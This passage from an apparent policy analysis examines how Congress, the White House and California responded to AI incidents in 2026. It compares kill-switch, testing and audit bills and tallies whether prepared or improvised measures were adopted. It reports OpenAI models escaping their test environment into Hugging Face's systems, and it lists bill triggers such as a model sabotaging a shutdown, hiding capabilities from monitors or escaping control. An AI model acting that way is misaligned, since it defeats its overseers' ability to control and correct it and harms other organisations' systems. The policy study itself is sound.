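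Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether Commerce had skipped an interagency and public-notice process set out in the 2018 act. They also asked whether it had tested comparable models from other companies and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before sending the letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Chatham House argued that the reversals confused investors and made it harder to cooperate with allies on AI risks.

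Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that sets a fair and transparent procedure.

On May 26, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, a frightened White House would respond to an AI cyber threat with whatever it could put together quickly, which they called "a recipe for overreach". The directive followed 17 days later. Trump had signed the order they wanted by then, but agencies had not yet built the framework, so the order did not prevent an improvised response.

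CSIS made the opposite criticism, that a voluntary order would probably change little about developers' behaviour because most leading ones already let CAISI test their models. The Congressional Research Service said the reviews could also fail if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short.

Both complaints have merit, and both arose because the government had no law that let it hold back a particular model for stated reasons and a limited time. Its formal policy was therefore weak, and when officials became alarmed they used an export rule written for other purposes. The directive then gave the voluntary policy some force. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

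### The unpublished framework

The order's deadline for the framework was August 1. On August 4 officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies, but the White House said it would not publish it, so what is known comes from people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either those abilities or those risks. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review they would keep it in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access. These restrictions would address a gap in many earlier proposals, since companies often use powerful models internally before releasing them.

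The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US policymakers.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute saw what was effectively a licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House in September to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on September 10. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

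At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that they promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them. The audits are an improvement on Biden's 2023 commitments, which had no way to monitor whether companies kept their word. The audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone outside the companies sees the results.

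## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and the bills already written

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. By then members of Congress had written at least four bills or drafts on the dangers of advanced AI, so the breach was a good test of the advice to keep proposals ready. Congress has passed none of these proposals. California had enacted two AI safety bills by mid-September, both introduced in February 2025.

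### The texts in Congress

| Date | Text | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Compulsory federal testing of the largest models |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with a three-year override of some state laws |
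| June 2026 | Bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran | A federal framework for reporting AI incidents |
| July 13 (draft), July 23 (introduced) | AI Kill Switch Act, by Representative Ted Lieu and Moran | A duty to be able to shut models down, and a federal power to order it |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders, developed from the June draft |
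| By September 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by Senator Mark Warner | Testing and risk management |
| By September 2026 | Bill by Senator John Kennedy | A kill switch that companies control, not the government |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the strictest. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that nobody could release such a model, even as open source, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

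The Obernolte–Trahan draft runs to 269 pages (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and much of it covers other subjects, such as schools and the workforce. Its safety rules came largely from the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found some provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join him. The draft was therefore only partly a response to Mythos, and it was already public when the breach occurred.

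On July 23 the same six members who had released the draft introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. It places more duties on bigger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. For companies that had spent $10 billion, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough. (The two higher tiers have revenue thresholds as well.)

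The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock does not list such a power among the June draft's main safety provisions. The sponsors probably added it in response to Commerce's June 12 directive against Anthropic, because the bill would make this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, dated July 21, already describes the power, so OpenAI's announcement that day is very unlikely to have prompted it. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, did cite the breach when the group introduced the bill.

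### When the Kill Switch Act was written

The posted text of Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI did. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, and BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that they had done so in light of it.

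The bill therefore passes the date test, unless someone had privately told its drafters about the breach, and there is no sign of that. The drafters were probably responding to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) complains that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. The breach gave the sponsors a much better occasion to present the bill. The bill counts as a prepared response to the breach, but the posted text was only ten days old when they introduced it.

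The idea of requiring an off switch predates Lieu's bill. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a large model before they started training it. Both bills use a computing cost of more than $100 million, at market prices for cloud computing, to decide which models they cover, and both require someone to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu's staff may well have borrowed from the California bill, though they could also have chosen $100 million independently because it is a round number.

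The federal bill goes further than SB 1047 by letting the government order a shutdown. SB 1047 would have left that decision to the developer unless the state's attorney general obtained a court order. But the California bill was broader in that its shutdown duty expressly covered models still in training. The Kill Switch Act mentions stopping a model from answering requests and cutting off its users, but not halting its training.

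### Thresholds, triggers and penalties

U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a covered AI system and offer it to others. The Department of Homeland Security would require them to maintain the ability to restrict or shut down the system, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. It could order a shutdown or a milder restriction only after finding that one of these covered incidents had occurred:

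- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million.

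The FRONTIER Act's emergency power differs in most of its details.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Models used only inside the company | No express rule | Covered expressly |
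| Reasons given to the company | Not required | Required, with the conditions for lifting the order |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 days for a final one, which Commerce can renew |
| Challenge | Petition within 48 hours, while the order stays in force; appeals court within 60 days | Fast hearing at which Commerce must justify the order, then federal court |
| Highest daily penalty for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million per violation, with criminal liability if wilful |

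Under the Kill Switch Act, a petition would count as refused if Homeland Security did not answer it within five days. The FRONTIER Act would give much more protection to companies that objected to the unexplained directive of June 12.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach. It applies only to incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the exception ended when the models left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a court might accept either argument.

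The bill fits the June episode no better. Officials worried that people could get Fable 5 to help with hacking, not that it had resisted a shutdown or pursued its own goals. Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but the bill's emergency power might not have applied to either. The sponsors could probably fix this with a small amendment. More time for drafting and comment might have exposed the gap earlier.

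The reporting duty in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits the breach better, because the bill lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach to the government. The bill's emergency power would have been much harder to use, because nothing known about the breach suggests an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

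### Staff warnings and the Senate talks

On August 6 Lieu told CNBC (2026) that further hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass his bill that year. Hawley later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the company's role. In the letter, which required no new law, he asked Altman to answer 16 questions by October 1. The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

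Attention rose sharply in early September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed similar fears. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that these warnings had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, including the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill. Their letter cited recent hacks by AI agents, so the July breach still supported their case.

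The most influential senators, Amy Klobuchar, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, were negotiating a separate bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of their motive. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go.

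The senators' bill had the best chance of reaching the Senate floor, but it was the only prominent one without a finished text. Aides said that it built on a bill Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The senators had still not agreed on its central duty. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

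Republican leaders elsewhere saw less need for a law. On September 15 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that halting development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Donald Trump had called the fears a "hoax" and said that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote soon.

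The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to his own kill-switch bill. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them too.

Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill were at a standstill on September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the parties still had no agreement, so any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz may have wanted to protect his committee's bill, or he may have disliked Warner's. Two other Warner bills, on health-care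 cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate.

The companies' "morally binding" accord with Trump came at the end of the same month, and its outside audits overlap with what the FRONTIER Act would require. Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The accord fit Johnson's view that companies should regulate themselves, and it gave members reluctant to vote for a law another reason to wait.

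### The dispute over state laws

Preemption had been a problem for the House bills since June. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The milder Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

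Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, called this a "generational mistake". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but opposed it as written, because no existing preemption law used the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts might read the phrase broadly. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

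The FRONTIER Act moved a long way toward that exchange. It would bar new state duties on those subjects but preserve laws of general application and laws protecting children. Criticism of the June draft may have led to a better text within seven weeks, which is a good argument for publishing a proposal early. But in September, Roll Call reported that some safety advocates and Democrats still disliked the bill because it would override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed replacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

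The Kill Switch Act has no clause overriding state AI laws. Carson's group and the Alliance for Secure AI both endorsed it. Both also criticized preemption in the June draft, so that draft, the most developed House text, lacked supporters that the much newer act had.

### Why no bill became law

Congress had several bills to choose from but had not agreed on one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have put the Energy Department in charge, the Kill Switch Act would have given the job to Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would have created a new office at Commerce. Members who wanted a federal law could each support a different bill, and Roll Call found that none had enough backing. In California in 2025, two companion-chatbot bills had similarly divided child-safety groups.

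The finished bills also mostly lacked sponsors who could bring them to a vote. Bullock described Obernolte and Trahan as relatively junior members without clear support from their leaders. Lieu was in the House minority. Thune and Cruz had much more control over the Senate's agenda, but they were still negotiating their own text. A finished draft that Cruz and Klobuchar both accepted might have gone to committee in early September, when interest was highest.

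Even then it would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, House floor time from Johnson, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Those obstacles probably explain the failure better than the missing text does. Trump had accepted voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409, so he might have signed a bill that did little more than put such tests into law. Hawley described his own bill partly in those terms, saying he wanted to add "a little more process" to what the administration already did informally. But his bill bans release without compliance, which Trump was very unlikely to accept.

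Congress also had little time. The House planned to leave for six weeks and return only after the election, and Warner expected the Senate to be away until then too. OpenAI was asking congressional offices for a law at the time, so industry opposition was at least not uniform. The episode is a good example of the distinction some of Kingdon's critics draw between reaching the agenda and being adopted. The breach and the warnings put AI safety on Congress's agenda, but the bills then stalled over the usual questions of votes, party and jurisdiction.

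Democrats had won control of both chambers in November 2026, so any sponsors who reintroduced the expiring bills in January would face different congressional leaders but the same president. LaCasse had reported in September that House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Lieu was one of its promoters, but members whose committees already deal with AI may resist it.

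Foreign policy could also complicate the Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk abroad of a "kill switch" on US technology. Other governments had just seen Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models without warning. A statute with that name would make Rubio's task harder, although a published procedure might worry allies less than another private letter from the Commerce Department.

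### California's two audit laws

In February 2025, about 17 months before OpenAI announced the breach, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405. Newsom had signed both by mid-September 2026, LaCasse reported.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent organisations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from selling audits that the law covers. Neither has a shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047.

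The laws pass the date test easily, but their link to the breach is weak. Both bills were introduced in 2025, so they had to pass the legislature by August 31, 2026, the end of California's two-year session, with or without a breach. Publicity about AI hacking may have won some votes or encouraged Newsom to sign, but there is no evidence that the bills suddenly sped up, as the DEFIANCE Act did in January.

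The California laws also required less than the main federal bills. California did not need to settle a dispute over preemption or find 60 votes in a divided Senate, and Newsom was willing to sign bills that built up an auditing profession. Because the laws take time to work, they could have done nothing about the July breach and may still have little effect if a similar one happens in 2027. But competent auditors are scarce, and a state that required audits immediately might get only paperwork.

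The proposed federal FRONTIER Act could still limit what California does with its new system. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning outside audits and independent verification. California could perhaps keep its register, but a later requirement that frontier developers hire the state's assessors would be open to legal challenge.

### Klonick's objection

Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that alarm was leading Congress to the wrong remedy. She wrote that OpenAI had presented a failure of its own precautions as proof of its models' power. She connected this to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise its products.

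Klonick argued that a kill switch is a solution to a machine too powerful to control, but that the breach revealed an ordinary company with poor safeguards and no outside supervision. She wanted compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing practices, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warned that a bad regulatory system is hard to replace, citing website cookie notices as an example. She said export controls could already serve as a kill switch and asked what a new one would add.

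The reasons Lieu and Moran had given for their bill six days earlier answer part of the objection. They noted that no federal law required developers to keep a working means of stopping their systems, and argued that the use of export controls in June showed the government needed "clear authority and process". Their bill also requires incident reports and the preservation of evidence after an emergency order, both of which would help investigators whether the cause was a powerful model or a careless company.

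The dates weaken Klonick's explanation further. Lieu's staff had a draft on July 13, eight days before OpenAI published its account, so the account cannot have shaped that draft, though it may have helped the bill get attention. Congress also had bills proposing remedies other than a kill switch. Moran's June bill covered incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act combined reporting with audits and duties covering internal use. These bills contained much of Klonick's programme, and Congress did not pass them either.

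Her criticism of the Kill Switch Act itself is stronger. The bill excludes structured testing, so it is poorly suited to an accident during a structured test. It also would not have given Hugging Face a right to compensation. The FRONTIER Act would protect its licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The sponsors may have thought that nobody would take on the work without such protection. But the protection would remove one of the main reasons for an assessor to be careful, and leave catching bad assessments largely to the new office at Commerce.

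## What preparation changed: speed, adoption, fit and durability

Across 21 measures that followed AI incidents, governments adopted prepared texts less often than improvised ones. Congress had several finished texts when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and it has passed none of them. California wrote a chatbot law almost from scratch and had it signed within a year of the lawsuit that prompted it. But the overall difference is weak evidence against preparation, because most of the prepared texts were bills in the US Congress, which passed almost nothing on AI, whether prepared or improvised.

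### The record

A measure counts as adopted here if it received every required approval, even if a court or a later president undid it. Voluntary commitments count, although they have no legal force, but investigations don't because they impose no new duty. This section leaves out California's two audit laws of 2026 because there is little evidence that the breach influenced their passage. It also leaves out the September 2026 commitments because nobody has shown where their text came from. The DEFIANCE Act appears twice because senators wrote it after one incident and had it ready when the next occurred.

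Times run from the trigger and are approximate where only the month is known.

| Measure | Trigger | Earliest prior text | Time to formal proposal | Time to legal effect | Status, December 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on cloned voices | New Hampshire robocall | 1991 | 10 days | 18 days | In force | Prepared |
| UK creation offence | Grok images | September 2024 | Before trigger | 39 days | In force | Prepared |
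| California AB 2655 | Harris video | February 2024 | Before trigger | 159 days | Struck down, on appeal | Prepared |
| California AB 2839 | Harris video | By June 2024 | Before trigger | 53 days | Struck down | Prepared |
| Morelle's bill | Swift images | December 2022 | Before trigger | None | Not adopted | Prepared |
| No AI FRAUD Act | Swift images | January 2024 | Before trigger | None | Not adopted | Prepared |
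| Protect Elections Act | Harris video | September 2023 | Before trigger | None | Not adopted | Prepared |
| DEFIANCE Act, second version | Grok images | January 2024 | Before trigger | None | Passed the Senate only | Prepared |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Hugging Face breach | 2025 | Before trigger | None | Pending | Prepared |
| Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face breach | July 13, 2026 | 7 days | None | Pending | Prepared |
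| FRONTIER Act | Hugging Face breach | June 2026 | 7 days | None | Pending | Prepared |
| DEFIANCE Act, first version | Swift images | 2022, for remedies | Under a week | None | Expired | Mixed |
| Take It Down Act | Texas school case | 2016, for real images | 8 months | 19 months for crimes, 31 for removal | In force | Mixed |
| Executive Order 14110 | ChatGPT | 1950, for the power | 334 days | 334 days | Revoked | Mixed |
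| EU nudification ban | Grok images | AI Act, for fines | 12 weeks | 338 days | In force | Mixed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Claude Mythos | 2024 testing agreements | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | In force | Mixed |
| July 2023 commitments | ChatGPT | None known | 233 days | None, voluntary | Still standing | Improvised |
| California SB 243 | Setzer lawsuit | 2018, for one notice | 3 months | Signed after 12 months | In force | Improvised |
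| California AB 1064 | Setzer lawsuit | None known | 4 months | None | Vetoed | Improvised |
| GUARD Act | Raine lawsuit | None known | 2 months | None | Pending | Improvised |
| Commerce directive to Anthropic | Fable 5 release | 2018, for the power only | 3 days | 3 days | Withdrawn | Improvised |

Governments adopted eleven of the 21. Separating Congress from everyone else changes the picture completely:

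| Adopted | Prepared | Mixed | Improvised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills in the US Congress | 0 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| All other measures | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 4 of 11 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Congress passed one measure in ten, and the other bodies adopted ten in eleven. Within each row, readiness makes no visible difference.

None of these fractions should be treated as a rate. Even if the cases were independent draws from a larger population, three adoptions in five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate, and four in eleven would give about 11% to 69%. The cases are also not independent. Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on the same day, the same White House office led the work on the 2023 commitments and the order, and the 21 rows share only eleven triggers.

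The totals also depend on which bills are counted. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) mentions Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates the introduction of Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act to July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. Warner's staff had presumably finished the bill before the announcement. Counting both bills as prepared responses would mean that four of thirteen were adopted. Outside Congress, the adoption rate is surely too high, because the record omits most of the state bills that did not pass.

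### Speed: drafts and laws already in force

Drafting rarely took long, although Premise 1 was that policy windows are too short for anyone to draft a measure from scratch. Four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act within a week of the Swift images, and Commerce wrote its directive within three days of Fable 5's release. Padilla needed about three months for SB 243.

A ready draft can save no more than the time that drafting would have taken. For the first DEFIANCE Act, that would be less than a week, compared with the year the bill spent in Congress. For SB 243, it would be at most a quarter of the time the bill took. It is hard to find any saving for Take It Down. The wording of its offence for real images had existed since 2016, yet Cruz introduced the bill eight months after the Texas incident, and Congress took eleven more months to pass it.

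The Commerce directive, the FCC ruling and the British offence took legal effect fastest, at 3, 18 and 39 days. All three relied on existing statutes, although it is doubtful that the statute behind the directive authorized it. Only a cabinet secretary, five commissioners or a minister still had to act. An enacted statute is much stronger preparation than a bill in committee, and advocates can't secure one by drafting alone.

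The second DEFIANCE Act illustrates the difference. It passed the Senate 15 days after Grok's image feature appeared, about as fast as the British minister moved. But when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol in November, CBS News reported her saying that she had made the same request there "ten months ago". Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, describes the Speaker's decision on a floor vote as the only remaining obstacle. The bill would also need the president's signature, but its text was already written.

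The best evidence for premise 1 comes from the Senate talks of September 2026. On September 16, Everett and Gold judged the window for Congress to act before the midterms "essentially shut". The window lasted less than two weeks if it opened with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic early that month, or two months if it opened with Hugging Face's disclosure. Either is a short time to pass a law on such a contentious subject, and the senators with the most influence were still arguing over what their bill should require.

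Yet the bills that were finished by then fared no better. In other cases, attention lasted long enough for people who started late. New lawsuits kept California's legislators interested in chatbots for a year, and a fixed deadline in August kept the EU's omnibus moving after the Grok scandal had faded. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some windows, and it isn't obvious beforehand which ones.

### Adoption: readiness against its rivals

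According to premise 2, governments responding to an incident mostly adopt what was ready. Of the eleven adopted measures, four were prepared, four mixed and three improvised. Eight therefore drew on something important that existed before the incident, but seven had important parts that officials or legislators wrote afterwards. These counts can be used to argue either for or against the premise.

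Readiness has to be compared with other explanations for adoption. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) attributes that law's success largely to a highly visible, emotional harm that was easy to explain to the public. It also mentions both parties' concern for minors and Melania Trump's support. Visible harm and young victims probably explain why Congress paid attention, but they can't explain why it passed Cruz's bill and not Morelle's.

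Narrowness doesn't consistently explain adoption either. Morelle's narrow bill failed, while Biden signed an order that touched nearly every federal agency. But a narrow measure does seem to have an advantage when a governor is considering a broader one at the same time, as when Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

The evidence better supports weak opposition as an explanation for adoption. When the Senate took up the DEFIANCE Act and the Protect Elections Act by unanimous consent in July 2024, only the Protect Elections Act met an objection. Both texts were finished, so readiness can't account for the difference. Opposition matters less where a majority is enough. Trade groups opposed SB 243, for example, and it still became law.

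A suitable legislative vehicle made the EU's ban possible, and vehicles also matter in Congress. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) found that more Senate bills become law inside House laws than on their own. LegBranch suggests this is because such provisions attract less notice, so members probably judge them more on their merits than on party lines. A list of named bills would miss any AI provision that became law this way, so the one-in-ten figure may understate what Congress passed. The only known attempt among these cases failed when the December 2024 spending deal, which included Take It Down, collapsed.

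The remaining explanation is support from the executive, which is partly circular because a president or governor normally has to sign a law. Early support is more informative. Two days after the Harris video appeared, Newsom promised to outlaw it, and Biden had staff working on AI three times a week. By contrast, Roll Call reported in September 2026 that consensus was elusive and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. The next Congress will have the same difficulty. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that its AI bills will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light rules. Londono welcomes this constraint, which opponents of light rules will also face.

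Each measure's progress depended on whether the person who controlled the next step wanted it. That person was a committee chair for Take It Down, the Speaker for DEFIANCE and a minister for the British offence. Having a text ready helps a supportive official act but does little to win an official's support.

### What research on disasters adds

Physical disasters give political scientists more cases to study. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls these "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem. His evidence included testimony to Congress. He coded each witness by affiliation and tone, among other things, according to student notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare. This let him see who became active after an event and what they wanted.

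In a 1998 article on the same four kinds of event, Birkland found that most changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue and others to contain it. The effects depended on the event and on how the people working on the subject were organised.

The most relevant contrast here is between earthquakes and hurricanes, which are both recurring natural disasters. According to another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes, discussion of earthquakes centred on reducing the damage from future ones, while discussion of hurricanes centred on relief for victims. Birkland attributed this difference to a more cohesive coalition of people concerned with earthquakes. If he is right, it matters how united a policy's advocates are, as well as how ready the draft is. Advocates for AI rules have often been divided, as they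 were over California's two chatbot bills and over federal preemption.

Birkland's book also contains perhaps the best example in favor of having proposals ready. According to the publisher's description, outrage over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock. The history of intimate-image law is somewhat similar, since federal drafts circulated for nine years before Take It Down. But Congress had ignored scandals during those years, so something other than the arrival of an incident ended the wait.

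AI policy can borrow only so much from research on focusing events. Testimony shows what people discussed, but a busy hearing can lead to no law. Nobody chooses the date or magnitude of an earthquake, whereas Anthropic decided when and how to announce Mythos. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of this research, warns that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields, and AI spans several fields.

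### Ready bills that no incident carried

All of the comparisons so far start from an incident, so they leave out proposals that were ready when no incident followed, as do stories about successful laws. This selection problem makes preparation look more effective than it is, because people remember only the drafts that were ready when a crisis came.

Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the 118th Congress alone, according to Brookings, and none attracted support comparable to the Take It Down Act's. One of the better-known was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It would require companies that make decisions with automated systems to assess those systems for bias, privacy and security. Its supporters followed the advice to keep a text available, but the bill has not passed despite several years of rising public concern about AI.

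The nature of the harm probably explains much of this. A job applicant rejected by screening software usually never learns why, and someone who suspects discrimination needs evidence from many decisions over a long time. The harm therefore produces no single event or image for newspapers to report. By contrast, at least 47 states had passed some law on deepfakes by July 2025. Advice to wait for a crisis doesn't help much with harms that are unlikely to produce one.

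If each of those 150 bills counted as a ready proposal, the success rate for preparation would be close to zero. That would be unfair to preparation, since members introduce many bills to make a point and never seriously try to pass them. Improvisation also benefits from its own selection effect, because its failures are harder to find than those of preparation. An aide who starts a bill after a scandal and gives up two weeks later leaves no public record.

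Bills can also advance without a crisis. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would require platforms to remove deepfakes not licensed by the person shown (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The vote came five months after the Grok images and was part of a broader effort on children's safety.

### How much law is old text

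Studies of text reuse help quantify the selection problem. Wilkerson and colleagues used text matching to find that 312 of the 432 substantive sections (72%) in the 2010 health-care law matched sections of earlier bills. The matches came from 204 bills, only four of which became law in their own right. Looking back from the finished law, most of it seems to have been prepared in advance.

Looking forward from the bills gives a very different impression. Members introduced 11,081 bills in that Congress, and the researchers found policy ideas from just 779 of them, about 7%, in later laws. The study left out some subjects, such as tariffs and public land, where bills are too alike for the method to work. The two figures are compatible because a large law needs a lot of text and takes it from existing proposals, but most proposals are never used.

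Given the 72% figure, we should expect an AI policy provision to have an ancestor, so finding one is weak evidence that anyone's preparation mattered. The figure also makes the EU's ban and the removal rule in Take It Down more interesting, since neither has a close ancestor in earlier legislation on the same subject.

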